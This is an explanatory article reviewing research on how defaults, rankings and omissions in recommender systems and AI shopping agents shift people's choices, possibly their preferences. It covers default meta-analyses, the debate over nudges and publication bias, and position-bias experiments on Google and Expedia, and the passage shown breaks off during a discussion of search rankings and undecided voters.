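# How defaults, rankings and omissions in automated recommendation shape what people want

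## What are defaults, rankings and omissions in automated recommendation?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person. Examples include search engines, social feeds, online shops and chatbots that suggest products. These systems influence people through choice architecture, the way options are presented, which can affect what a person picks even when every option remains open to her. A default is the option she gets if she makes no active choice. A ranking puts some items ahead of others and creates position bias, meaning that an item is noticed or chosen more because of its place, apart from its quality. An omission occurs when the system leaves out an available, relevant option without telling her. All three can change what people choose. It is harder to establish whether they also change what people want, because a person can choose differently while wanting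 the same things as before.

### From a request to a purchase

Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant for a quiet kettle under 50 dollars, and a minute later one is on its way to her home. Commercial systems already do most of this. Retail Brew's *Amazon's latest AI bet is about helping people 'decide' what to buy* (2025) reported that Amazon added a button called Help Me Decide to its shopping app in October 2025. The button offers what Amazon calls "one clear recommendation", with an explanation, and shows a cheaper and a more expensive alternative only to shoppers who ask for more. Alexa for Shopping, which followed in May 2026, can also make the purchase. Amazon explains that its Buy for Me function orders eligible products from other shops using the customer's primary address and credit card. That makes Alexa for Shopping an AI agent, a system built on a language model that searches,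 compares and chooses or buys for a person. Its predecessor, Rufus, had more than 300 million users in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Shopping this way also takes fewer and fewer steps. Tate's *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (2026) reported that some US customers would be able to shop by text message, at first by invitation.

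A recommender selects items in several stages between receiving a request and producing a ranked list. Engineers divide up these stages in slightly different ways, but the work is much the same. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) puts removing forbidden items first, while a textbook chapter published by Manning puts filtering after gathering candidates.

The system first **gathers candidates** from a catalogue that can run to billions of items, so this pass has to use little computation per item and cannot examine any of them in depth. A quiet kettle may drop out here if its seller never wrote the word "quiet" in the listing. This is the first stage at which items are omitted, and it can happen without anyone deciding to exclude them.

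**Filtering.** Rules then remove items that break the platform's policies, or that the person has already bought or seen. Some rules exclude items for technical reasons. *OnePiece* (2025), a case study from a recommendation contest run by the Chinese company Tencent, describes a system that discards every item absent from its training data. In a shop, this would exclude a kettle that was first listed last week. Other rules are commercial. According to Techlicious, Amazon's Auto Buy works only on items that ship from Amazon's own warehouses and charges the customer's default payment method, so it combines a filter with a default.

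**Scoring.** The system gives each remaining candidate a score that estimates the value of showing it to this person at this moment. The estimate usually comes from how people responded to items they were shown, and it is least reliable for items they were not shown. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, checked the predictions behind the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks by about 4 percent in categories the user had recently seen and by about 15 percent in other categories.

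In the **ordering** stage, the system sorts the candidates by score and then rearranges them for other purposes, such as variety, so that the page isn't filled with near-identical kettles. *E2E-GRec* (2025) also lists fairness and monetization among the usual goals of this stage. Ranking can also be used for steering, which means presenting options so that people choose what benefits the operator or a paying seller. The shopper sees only the final order and cannot tell from it whether a kettle moved up because it is quiet or because it earns the shop a better margin.

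Recommenders omit items again at the display stage, because a screen has few places and a spoken answer may have only one. On Taobao, the system scores hundreds of candidates for every request and never shows many of them. Fan and colleagues tested whether this second round of omission removes only poor material. They stored high-scoring videos that users had not seen for up to 30 days and offered back those from categories new to the user. People watched these videos at 1.03 times the platform's average rate, and the number of categories they discovered rose by 3.47 percent. When the researchers showed random unfamiliar videos instead, they found no significant gain. The system had therefore left out many videos for lack of space that people were willing to watch.

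**Preselection or purchase.** Finally, the system may fill in the quantity, address and card, and choose the kettle. Defaults differ in who set them. Amazon describes an auto-buy feature that buys a kettle the shopper has already picked once its price reaches her target, so the default carries out her own earlier decision. If the assistant picked the kettle, she gets someone else's choice by default.

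When a system suggests only one kettle, ranking, omission and default all influence the buyer at once. The kettle comes first, its rivals are absent, and accepting it takes the least effort. A record of the sale cannot show which of these led to the purchase.

### Choice, belief, habit and preference

We also can't tell from the sale what changed in the buyer, if anything did. It could have been her choice, her belief about the kettle's quality, a habit, or her preference.

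Researchers can show that an arrangement changes people's *choices* by randomly assigning shoppers to one of two arrangements of the same kettles and counting what each group buys. Most of the evidence on defaults and rankings comes from experiments like this, and it is good evidence about choices.

A *belief about quality* may change as well, since a shopper can take the top place as a sign that a kettle is good. To detect this, researchers have to ask her how quiet she expects each kettle to be, and how sure she is, before and after she sees the recommendation. If she buys the top kettle because she now expects it to be the quietest, she still values quiet as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates models in which preferences change because beliefs do from models in which a person's basic evaluations change. The distinction matters in practice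 because a belief about quality can be wrong, and using the kettle may correct it.

A *habit* is a repeated action that a familiar cue sets off without the person comparing the options again, such as tapping the first suggestion every time. Repeat purchases alone do not establish a habit. People may buy the same thing every year because they like it or because they do not know what else exists, and *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) points out that the difference matters greatly for their welfare. Researchers can test for a habit by changing the cue, for example by moving the item or removing the default, and checking whether the behaviour stops once the person has to look.

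A *preference*, in the sense relevant to what people want, is a lasting disposition to value one thing over another. Some philosophers and economists, known as behaviourists, instead treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choices, so a default that reliably alters choices alters preferences by definition. Mentalists reply that "preferences are states of mind whereas choices are actions", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and that people have preferences about things they can never choose between, such as which lottery prize to win. Whether a default that changes people's choices also changes their preferences is an open question only on the mentalist view.

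What people want is hard to measure because neither clicks nor answers to questions reveal it directly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the categories they went on to click. For 77 percent of readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests. But the overlap between a reader's declared categories and her most-read ones averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. Readers may describe themselves badly, and clicks partly reflect what the feed offered that day, so we can't tell from this gap which measure is closer to the truth.

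A convincing test of whether a system changed a shopper's preference would later show her all the kettles, with the same information about each and no default or favoured position, and check whether she still leaned towards the kind the system had once pushed. Even then, tastes drift for many reasons, so her choice would need to be compared with what she would have wanted otherwise. A *preference shift* is a change in preference caused by what a system showed, measured against what would have happened without it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains why this is difficult to measure. A system's logs record how a user behaved under one policy, or rule for selecting what to show, but not what she would have come to prefer had a different policy run from her first visit. A randomized experiment can supply the missing history for groups of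 people, but for a single person it has to come from a model.

### A model of choice from a partial list

A formal model helps show how much people's choices can change while their preferences stay the same. It starts from the consideration set, the options a person weighs, which are usually far fewer than those available. Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023), in *Consider or Choose?*, give the example of a traveller who filters five hundred hotels by rating, price and stars and ends up comparing three. They also cite older measurements for supermarket goods, in which shoppers considered an average of 3.9 brands of deodorant, 4.0 of coffee and 3.3 of frozen dinners. A recommender system does some of this narrowing before people start their own.

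In the model, the probability of choosing item *j* is a sum over all the consideration sets that contain it. Each term multiplies the probability of that set by the item's share within it:

$$P(j)=\sum_{C \ni j}\pi(C)\,\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{k\in C}e^{u_k}}$$

Here π(*C*) is the probability that the person considers exactly the set *C*, and *u* is an item's utility, or how much she values it. The fraction is the logit share, a standard formula that gives items with higher utility a larger share without giving the best one everything. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use the general form of the sum, and Long and Morrow (2015), in *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?*, write it with logit shares. Because π describes attention and *u* describes tastes, a system can change what she considers without changing her tastes.

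If three kettles have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, their exponentials are about 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 5.37. When everyone considers all three, their shares of sales are about 51, 31 and 19 percent. If the recommender leaves out the best kettle, the second kettle's share doubles to about 62 percent (1.65 out of 2.65), even though nobody's tastes have changed.

The same model covers defaults and rankings. In Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's version for defaults, a person is either "asleep" and takes the default, or awake and chooses from all the options. In the version for separate items, each item has its own probability of being noticed, which can depend partly on its position on the page. The attention figures in the table are invented. In the default case, 60 percent of people are asleep, and in the ranked cases, people have a 100, 60 and 30 percent chance of noticing the items in first,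 second and third place.

| Arrangement | Best kettle | Middle kettle | Worst kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone considers all three | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Best kettle omitted | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Worst kettle preselected | 20% | 12% | 67% |
| Listed best, middle, worst | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Listed middle, worst, best | 17% | 64% | 19% |

The utilities are the same in every row, but an analyst who saw only the sales and assumed that everyone had considered all three kettles would infer different tastes from each row.

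The example leaves out the option of buying nothing, which Long and Morrow include. If that option has a utility of 0, omitting the best kettle raises the second-best kettle's share from 26 to 45 percent, and the share of people who go without a kettle rises from 16 to 27 percent. A larger simplification in the model is that a person who considers an item sees everything relevant about it, and the arrangement affects only attention. If shoppers treat a preselected kettle as expert advice, the arrangement also changes their beliefs, and therefore *u*.

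Researchers can sometimes separate attention from taste in real data. If people weigh every option, raising the price of the default by 100 dollars should prompt as much switching as cutting the price of every rival by 100 dollars. If they are inattentive, the first change may prompt them to consider the alternatives, while the second will go unnoticed. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use this asymmetry to estimate how often people consider each option. They tested the method in a laboratory experiment where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. From the choices alone, it accurately recovered both the probability that each good had been available and the participants' preferences. The method needs plenty of price variation and some assumptions about what draws attention, and a shop's ordinary sales records may not meet these requirements.

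### The need for a stated comparison

Any list has a first item, and a screen that holds ten kettles leaves out the eleventh. Some ordering and exclusion are unavoidable, so it makes little sense to ask how much a ranking influences people compared with no ranking at all. The effect of one arrangement is always relative to another, and its size depends on both.

In the table's attention figures, the best kettle takes 72 percent of sales when it is at the top of the list. The effect of the top place is 55 percentage points compared with the list that puts the kettle third, and 29 points compared with a random order, in which it would take 43 percent on average. Both figures are correct, but reporting either without its comparison would mislead.

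The natural comparison for a ranking is often a random order, for a default an active choice in which people must pick something, and for an omission a fuller list. These alternatives aren't necessarily good for people. A random order is as likely to put a quiet kettle at the bottom as a noisy one, and a fuller list takes longer to read. Systems also tend to recommend what a person would have liked anyway, so a fair test of recommendations has to compare items that were equally likely to be recommended. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) did this on the film site MovieLens in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* to separate the effect of exposure from that of information.

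Choosing a comparison for measuring influence on preferences is partly a matter of judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures a system's influence as the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have under its policy and under a baseline policy, added up over time. It also acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. For example, a child's tastes will change a great deal under any feed, so someone has to decide which feed to use as the baseline.

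## How much does a default change what people choose?

When a form preselects an option, on average about 27 more people in every hundred end up with it than when they have to ask for it. This figure comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out version of a decision, in which people got the option unless they refused it, with an opt-in version, in which they got it only if they asked. The meta-analysis excluded comparisons between a default and a forced choice with no default, so the 27 points are the gap between two opposite defaults. If a forced choice would produce a result somewhere between the two, a default has a smaller effect when measured against that.

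The 27-point figure covers the 38 results that came from yes-or-no decisions. To include the rest, such as how much money people gave or invested, the authors used Cohen's *d*. It divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, *s*, which measures how widely individuals differ:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{opt-out}}-\bar{x}_{\text{opt-in}}}{s}$$

Across all 58 results, *d* was 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If donations followed a bell curve, this would mean that the average person in the opt-out group gave more than about 75 percent of the people in the opt-in group. For yes-or-no decisions, a formula called the arcsine transformation converts each pair of percentages to the same scale, where 0.68 can mean a rise from 33 to 67 percent or from 5 to 29 percent.

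The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a statistically significant increase in the number of people who took the default option, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant decrease. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying products and services, and smaller ones on environmental decisions. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold their consumer preferences less strongly. But they were comparing studies that different researchers had designed for different purposes, and the characteristics they coded left most of the variation unexplained. A shop therefore can't tell from the average what would happen if it preselected its most expensive kettle.

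### Correcting for unpublished results

The average effect in published studies will be too high if researchers tend not to publish experiments that fail. One sign of this publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern among default studies and found, if anything, the reverse. They used a method called trim and fill, which estimates the results that would make the spread of findings symmetrical. It added eight missing studies with large effects and raised *d* to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another replication of a strong effect, but caution that tests of this kind can mislead when results vary as much as these do.

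Most of the argument over publication bias has been about a larger and more varied collection of studies. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to the setting in which people choose that aim to alter behaviour without forbidding anything. These included reminders, food labels and comparisons with the neighbours' energy use, as well as defaults. The paper first reported an overall *d* of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and 0.62 for defaults. In this collection the small studies did report larger effects, and two teams then reanalysed the data.

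Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged results across many models of how publication bias might work, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data best. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections. Both teams found average effects of nudges close to zero.

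| Studies | Analysis | *d* before correction | *d* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults only | Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| All nudges | Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| All nudges | Szaszi and colleagues | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Nudges that change how options are arranged, including defaults | Maier and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Nudges that change information | Maier and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.00 |
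| Nudges that help people carry out their intentions | Maier and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Neither team published a corrected figure for defaults alone. The closest figure is for nudges that change how options are arranged, a group that also includes changes in the effort an option takes and in the range of options on offer. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for that group undecided. With all the estimates included, the data were about equally likely whether or not there was an average effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, *d* rose to 0.23 and the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none.

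Critics of the corrections argue that a near-zero average is weak evidence about any particular nudge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both corrected models assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, so a curve centred near zero fits only if researchers left unpublished a great many experiments in which the nudge backfired. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot, and researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges with positive true effects have an average *d* of 0.26.

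In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) object to averaging the effects of such different nudges. The largest food effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. Averaging this with the effect of text messages about bedtime gives a number that describes neither. They also argue that the true average could be zero only if the well-known default effects were false or other nudges backfired badly enough to cancel them, and they find both implausible.

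Newer reviews have not settled the size of the effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudging. The average effect (*d* = 0.27) fell to about zero after they corrected for small studies, though they warn that such corrections can go too far. Defaults have done better than other nudges in direct comparisons. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a meta-analysis of 78 attempts to reduce meat-eating in canteens and restaurants. Making the plant-based dish the default cut meat consumption by 54 percent on average, while none of the five other kinds of nudge with any evidence had a significant effect. Only 12 of the 78 attempts used a default, so the 54 percent is a rough figure.

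The evidence that defaults work is therefore stronger than the evidence for nudges in general. Szaszi and colleagues expect little from most nudges but name defaults as an exception. They cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so they add no new evidence. We can be confident that some defaults change a great many choices, but much less confident in the average effect of 0.68. Even if that average were exactly right, it would be a poor forecast for a new default.

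### Saved effort, implied advice and the reference point

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a default. One is the effort of changing it. Accepting a preselected kettle takes one tap, while rejecting it means finding another and comparing the two, so a shopper may settle for the first if it seems good enough. Official rules can add to the effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

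People may also read a default as advice. If a shop makes one kettle the default, they may infer that the shop thinks it suits most people. Defaults influence people less when they doubt the motives of whoever set them.

The third explanation is that the default becomes the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. Losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, so giving up a feature that is already included can hurt more than adding it would please. Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012) describe in *The default pull* a well-known car insurance case that other researchers have explained this way. Pennsylvania gave drivers a full right to sue after an accident unless they chose a cheaper policy without it, and 75 percent kept the right. In New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, 20 percent paid for the full right. The drivers were not randomly assigned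 to a state, and effort or implied advice could also explain the gap.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations across their 58 results. Two trained raters judged how strongly each explanation was likely to apply, given the design of each study. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on implied advice or on the reference point, but the size of the effect did not vary with the score for effort. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, since few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to opt out.

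A Dutch experiment on pensions tested implied advice more directly. In *Default as advice?*, 1,076 people made hypothetical decisions, with no money at stake, about how their pension fund should handle sustainable investment and interest-rate risk. Without preselection, between 45 and 50 percent chose the option that was preselected for others. Preselecting it added 19 to 28 percentage points, and it still added 11 to 22 points when the researchers removed the implied advice. The effect was smaller without the advice in every comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that a default can work without implied advice, but not that such advice strengthens it. The researchers attribute the remaining effect to people choosing what took the least effort, though the preselected option could also have served as a reference point. People with low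 financial literacy seemed to respond more to the default.

### A boost in value

*The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* (Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues, 2025) reports that defaults changed what people paid attention to and how they valued the options when choosing between two products. The researchers tracked people's eyes as they chose and fitted mathematical models of the decision process to the results. The model that fitted best gave the default a bonus in value, the "golden halo" of the title. Defaults did not produce the quick, automatic decisions we would expect if people kept them to save effort.

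The model of choice from the previous section shows why sales figures could not have revealed this. There, the worst of three kettles took 67 percent of sales when it was preselected, because most shoppers were "asleep". Now suppose that every shopper is awake and weighs all three kettles, but that preselection adds a bonus *b* to the utility of the worst one:

$$P(\text{worst})=\frac{e^{0+b}}{e^{1}+e^{0.5}+e^{0+b}}$$

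With a bonus of about 2.2, the worst kettle takes 67 percent of sales, the best 20 percent and the middle one 12 percent, the same shares that the inattentive shoppers produced. An analyst would need other evidence, such as eye movements or decision times, to tell inattentive shoppers from attentive ones who had come to see the preselected kettle as better.

The bonus that Sullivan and colleagues found was large enough to increase choices of the default when it was a hedonic product, bought for pleasure. It had little effect when the default was a utilitarian product, bought for practical use, or when the default conflicted with a goal the person already had. A kettle is mostly a practical purchase, so these results would predict a smaller bonus for a default kettle than for a default box of chocolates. But they come from simple choices between two options, and a shopper who faces forty kettles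 has more reason to save effort by accepting the default.

The boost in value occurred while people were choosing, with the default on the screen. It sounds closer to a change in what people want than inattention does, but a change in preference would have to last after the default was removed.

### When people are unsure what they want

A default can also influence people who reject it. Dhingra and colleagues asked 82 students to divide ten points, worth 25 cents each, between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each student did this four times, picking from a shuffled list of 13 divisions. In three of the rounds, the computer had already selected the top option, as though by accident. That option was to keep everything, split the points equally or give everything away.

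The default that students saw in the first round affected how much of the $10 total they gave away over all four rounds. They gave an average of $1.47 if the first default was "keep everything", $2.09 if there was no default, $2.71 if it was an equal split, and $3.14 if it was "give everything away". Hardly anyone in the last group gave everything away, and the group chose the equal split about as often as the students who had seen it preselected.

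None of the usual three explanations fits this easily, since these students spent effort to search the list for something other than the default. Dhingra and colleagues propose that people are often unsure what they prefer and that the default affects how they work it out. In their model a person has several possible rankings of the options in mind, and her choice depends on which of them wins out at the time. The probability that she chooses option *x* when the default is *a* is

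$$P(x\mid a)=\sum_{s\,:\,x\text{ is first in }s}p(s\mid a)$$

where *s* is one possible ranking and *p*(*s* | *a*) is its probability given the default. A student who sees "give everything away" first asks herself whether she would like to do that, and thinks of reasons to be generous. She still decides against it, but those reasons make her more likely to settle on a ranking that puts the equal split first. The authors call this the default pull.

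Of the 69 students who answered questions afterwards, 20 had not noticed that anything was preselected, and only 3 of the 37 whom the researchers asked directly thought the preselection had affected their choices. The researchers treat these denials as evidence that students were not following implied advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because students could have taken the hint without admitting it. In a separate group, 18 of the 26 who had noticed the preselection suggested that the experimenters might be trying to influence them. The groups also had only about 20 students each, and the difference between "keep everything" and no default was not statistically significant.

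The default pull is the result in this literature that comes closest to a change in preference, and its authors describe it as one. They observed students making a run of similar choices within a single session. The students may have developed a new preference for generosity, or they may have made up their minds once and seen no reason to reconsider.

### From the choice to the outcome

A default that changes a choice may not change the eventual outcome. In *Defaults are not a panacea*, Kalkstein, De Lima and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 32,508 American high-school students on Advanced Placement courses, which teach college-level material and end with an exam. At the start of the school year, half the students saw an exam registration page with neither answer selected, while the others saw one with "Confirm registration" already selected. The default raised registration from 90.0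 to 91.5 percent. The following May, students in the default group took 76.9 percent of their exams, against 77.1 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The first effect was small partly because nine in ten students registered without a default, which left little room for an increase. The study also compared the default with an open question, which is a harder test than the opt-in comparison behind the 27-point average. The effect had disappeared by November, when teachers and school coordinators had to confirm the exam orders, often by asking students again with no option preselected. The exam fee seemed to matter much more than the default. Students took 96 percent of exams when a state programme reduced the fee and 63 percent when they had no reduction, although the researchers did not assign the reductions at random.

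Kalkstein and colleagues call the steps between a decision and its result the choice-to-outcome pathway. This pathway is long for organ donation. In a comparison of European countries that they cite, 86 to 99 percent of people counted as consenting donors where consent was the default, and 4 to 28 percent where it was not. Actual donation rates were only 1.16 to 1.56 times higher in the countries where consent was the default, because hospitals have their own rules and families can object. An online purchase has a much shorter pathway. When an AI agent orders the kettle it preselected, nobody asks the buyer about the choice again, and she has to return the kettle to undo it.

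At one large American company, enrolling employees automatically raised participation in the workplace retirement plan from 37 to 86 percent. But people save for retirement over decades and have many chances to change course. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early research had done, suggested that these policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income. Accounting for what happened later reduced that estimate to 0.6 percent. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 percent of income, and automatic increases alone added 0.2 percent.

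Much of the early gain was lost when people changed jobs. Some left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts as cash. Many also rejected the automatic increases. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, and 29 percent accepted the third. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance was higher among plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raised the estimated effect of automatic increases alone to 0.9 percent of income. *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that automatic enrolment had raised retirement balances by 4 to 5 percent of first-year pay eight years after hiring, which is also only about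 half a percent of pay a year.

The employees without a default closed much of the gap themselves. They joined later than their automatically enrolled colleagues but raised their contributions faster. For many of them, the default had a larger effect on when they started saving than on how much they wanted to save.

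## How much does being ranked first matter?

A ranking leaves more of the decision to the person than a default does, because she still has to pick something. Its effect is also harder to measure. The top item on a list usually gets the most clicks, but shops and search engines try to put the best items at the top, so a raw click count reflects both the item's quality and position bias.

### Separating appeal from position

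Researchers often separate the two with the examination model, which assumes that a person clicks on an item only if she looks at it and finds it appealing:

$$P(\text{click on item } i \text{ in position } k)=e_k\times a_i$$

Here *e* is the chance that she examines the position, and *a* is the item's appeal, the chance that she clicks on it if she examines it. Suppose a shop puts a kettle with an appeal of 0.3 in first place, which every shopper examines, and a better kettle, with an appeal of 0.4, in second place, which 60 percent examine. The first kettle gets clicks from 30 percent of shoppers (1 × 0.3) and the second from 24 percent (0.6 × 0.4). A recommender trained on raw clicks will score the worse kettle higher and keep it in first place, where it will keep getting more clicks.

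The shop can correct this by randomising the order. If each kettle spends half its time in each place, 24 percent of shoppers click the worse one and 32 percent click the better one. However, some customers see a worse list while the test runs. Reweighting mostly avoids this problem. The shop keeps its usual order but divides each kettle's click rate by the chance that shoppers look at its position, which gives 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4 for the better kettle. The shop must still estimate the 60 percent chance that shoppers look at second place, which it can do with a small randomised test. If 30 percent of shoppers click the worse kettle in first place and 18 percent click it in second, the ratio is 0.6.

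The model assumes that an item is equally appealing wherever it appears. If shoppers take the top place as a sign of quality, the ratio measures the effect of that belief as well as attention.

### Swapping results on Google

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the advantage of the top place on Google without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Eighty-five people used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024, producing 45,625 usable clicks.

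In Google's normal order, users clicked on the top result 43 percent of the time. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its click rate fell to 24 percent, a drop of more than two-fifths. When it was swapped with the third result, the rate fell to about 16 percent. The second result also lost 39 percent of its clicks when it moved to third place.

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Quality still mattered, since Google's own top choice did better in first place than the results the extension promoted there. In the examination model's terms, the ratio of 24 to 43 is 0.56, close to the invented 0.6 in the kettle example, though it includes any effect of trust as well as attention.

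Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with a European competition case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while giving its own service a prominent box. The researchers estimated that moving the top result down one place and adding ads and shopping boxes to the page reduced its clicks by 66 percent. That estimate comes from searches where Google displayed a shopping box, which made up only 3.2 percent of the data.

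These numbers are good evidence about clicks, but the sample was small, and the researchers recruited people they trusted, either personally or by email. The participants also knew the purpose of the study, although the analysis left out their first four days. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but only 1.1 percent of the clicks came from there.

### Clicks and bookings on Expedia

Clicking on a search result is free, so the Google experiment cannot show whether position also affects how people spend money. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, examined this with data from the travel site Expedia, which had listed hotels in random order for some customers. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, about a third of them with random lists.

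In the random lists, a hotel in one of the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a comparable hotel in 21st place or lower. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and to less than one point for places 16 to 20.

A hotel's position in the list had no detectable effect on whether people booked it after clicking on it. About 7 percent of clicks in the randomly ordered lists ended in a booking. The estimated difference in that rate between the top five places and those from 21st down was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. Hotels near the top sold more rooms overall, but only because more people opened their pages. If a high position had made people want a hotel more, those who opened its page should have booked it more often.

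On Expedia's normal lists, unlike the random ones, people who clicked on a hotel near the top were also more likely to book it, because Expedia tends to place the hotels that best suit its customers there. Ursu estimated that moving down one place was equivalent to an average price increase of $2.64, for hotels that cost about $160 a night. The later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the figure at $1.92. Earlier studies without random lists produced estimates as high as $35.

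Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so customers who saw a poor hotel at the top and gave up are missing. It also included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this distorts the totals but not the comparison between positions. Only 7 percent of the searches had two or more clicks, so few of these customers looked closely at several hotels before deciding.

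### Limited attention or trust in the ranking

As with defaults, people may pick the top item to save effort or because they trust its position as implied advice. If rank affects only which results people look at, someone who has looked at two results should choose the one that seems better, regardless of their order.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of 29 students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. To test whether this was simply because the first result was better, the researchers ran a second round in which they secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Students still tended to click on high-ranked results even when they had looked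 at more relevant ones, which the researchers call trust bias. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (largely the same team), came to the same conclusion.

The students did not trust the ranking completely, since they looked at more results when the page was in reverse order. The average position of the results they clicked on also moved down the page, from 2.66 to 4.03. Only 16 students in the second round produced usable eye-tracking data, with five or six in each group, so the size of the trust effect is very uncertain.

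*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016 and got a different result. Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance decided what they clicked on. Students with reversed pages spent 37.6 seconds looking at the results for each task, compared with 16.5 seconds for those with normal pages. People may have become less trusting over the decade between the experiments, as the title suggests. But many of these students were studying library and information management or related subjects, and may have been unusually good at judging search results.

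Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, placed the correct result at different positions on the first page of search results. When it was lower down, people searched longer but were less likely to find it.

Ursu tried to separate effort from trust in the Expedia data. On many pages, Expedia reserved the fifth place for an advertisement offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advertisement pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth place, but the hotel's rank among those listed stayed the same, so customers had no new reason to think less of it. Its chance of being clicked fell by about 1.8 percentage points, which Ursu attributes to the extra effort of reaching it.

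The result is suggestive, but it was only weakly significant before Ursu adjusted for differences between hotels and searches. The advertisement may have drawn some customers away, but the data do not record clicks on it. Customers may also judge a hotel by how far down the screen it appears, without counting the real hotels above it.

There is better evidence that people choose top-ranked items because of limited attention than because they trust the ranking. People clearly look less at lower items, and the studies that found an effect of trust were very small. Trust could still matter more in some settings than it did on Expedia, such as when a shopper buys the top kettle straight from a list. Expedia's users had to open a hotel's page before booking, so anyone who had expected too much of the top hotel could find out in time.

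### Search rankings and undecided voters

The largest claims about ranking concern elections. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates, said whom they would vote for, browsed mock search results and then chose again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but the order favoured one candidate for some people and a rival for others.

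In the first experiment, Americans chose between two Australian politicians whom they barely knew. Among 34 people whose results favoured candidate A, her support rose from 8 to 22. Among 34 whose results favoured candidate B, his support rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson combined these groups in a measure called vote manipulation power, or VMP:

$$\text{VMP}=\frac{x'-x}{x}=\frac{46-31}{31}\approx 48\%$$

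Here *x* is the number of people who supported the favoured candidate before the search (8 + 23), and *x′* is the number afterwards (22 + 24).

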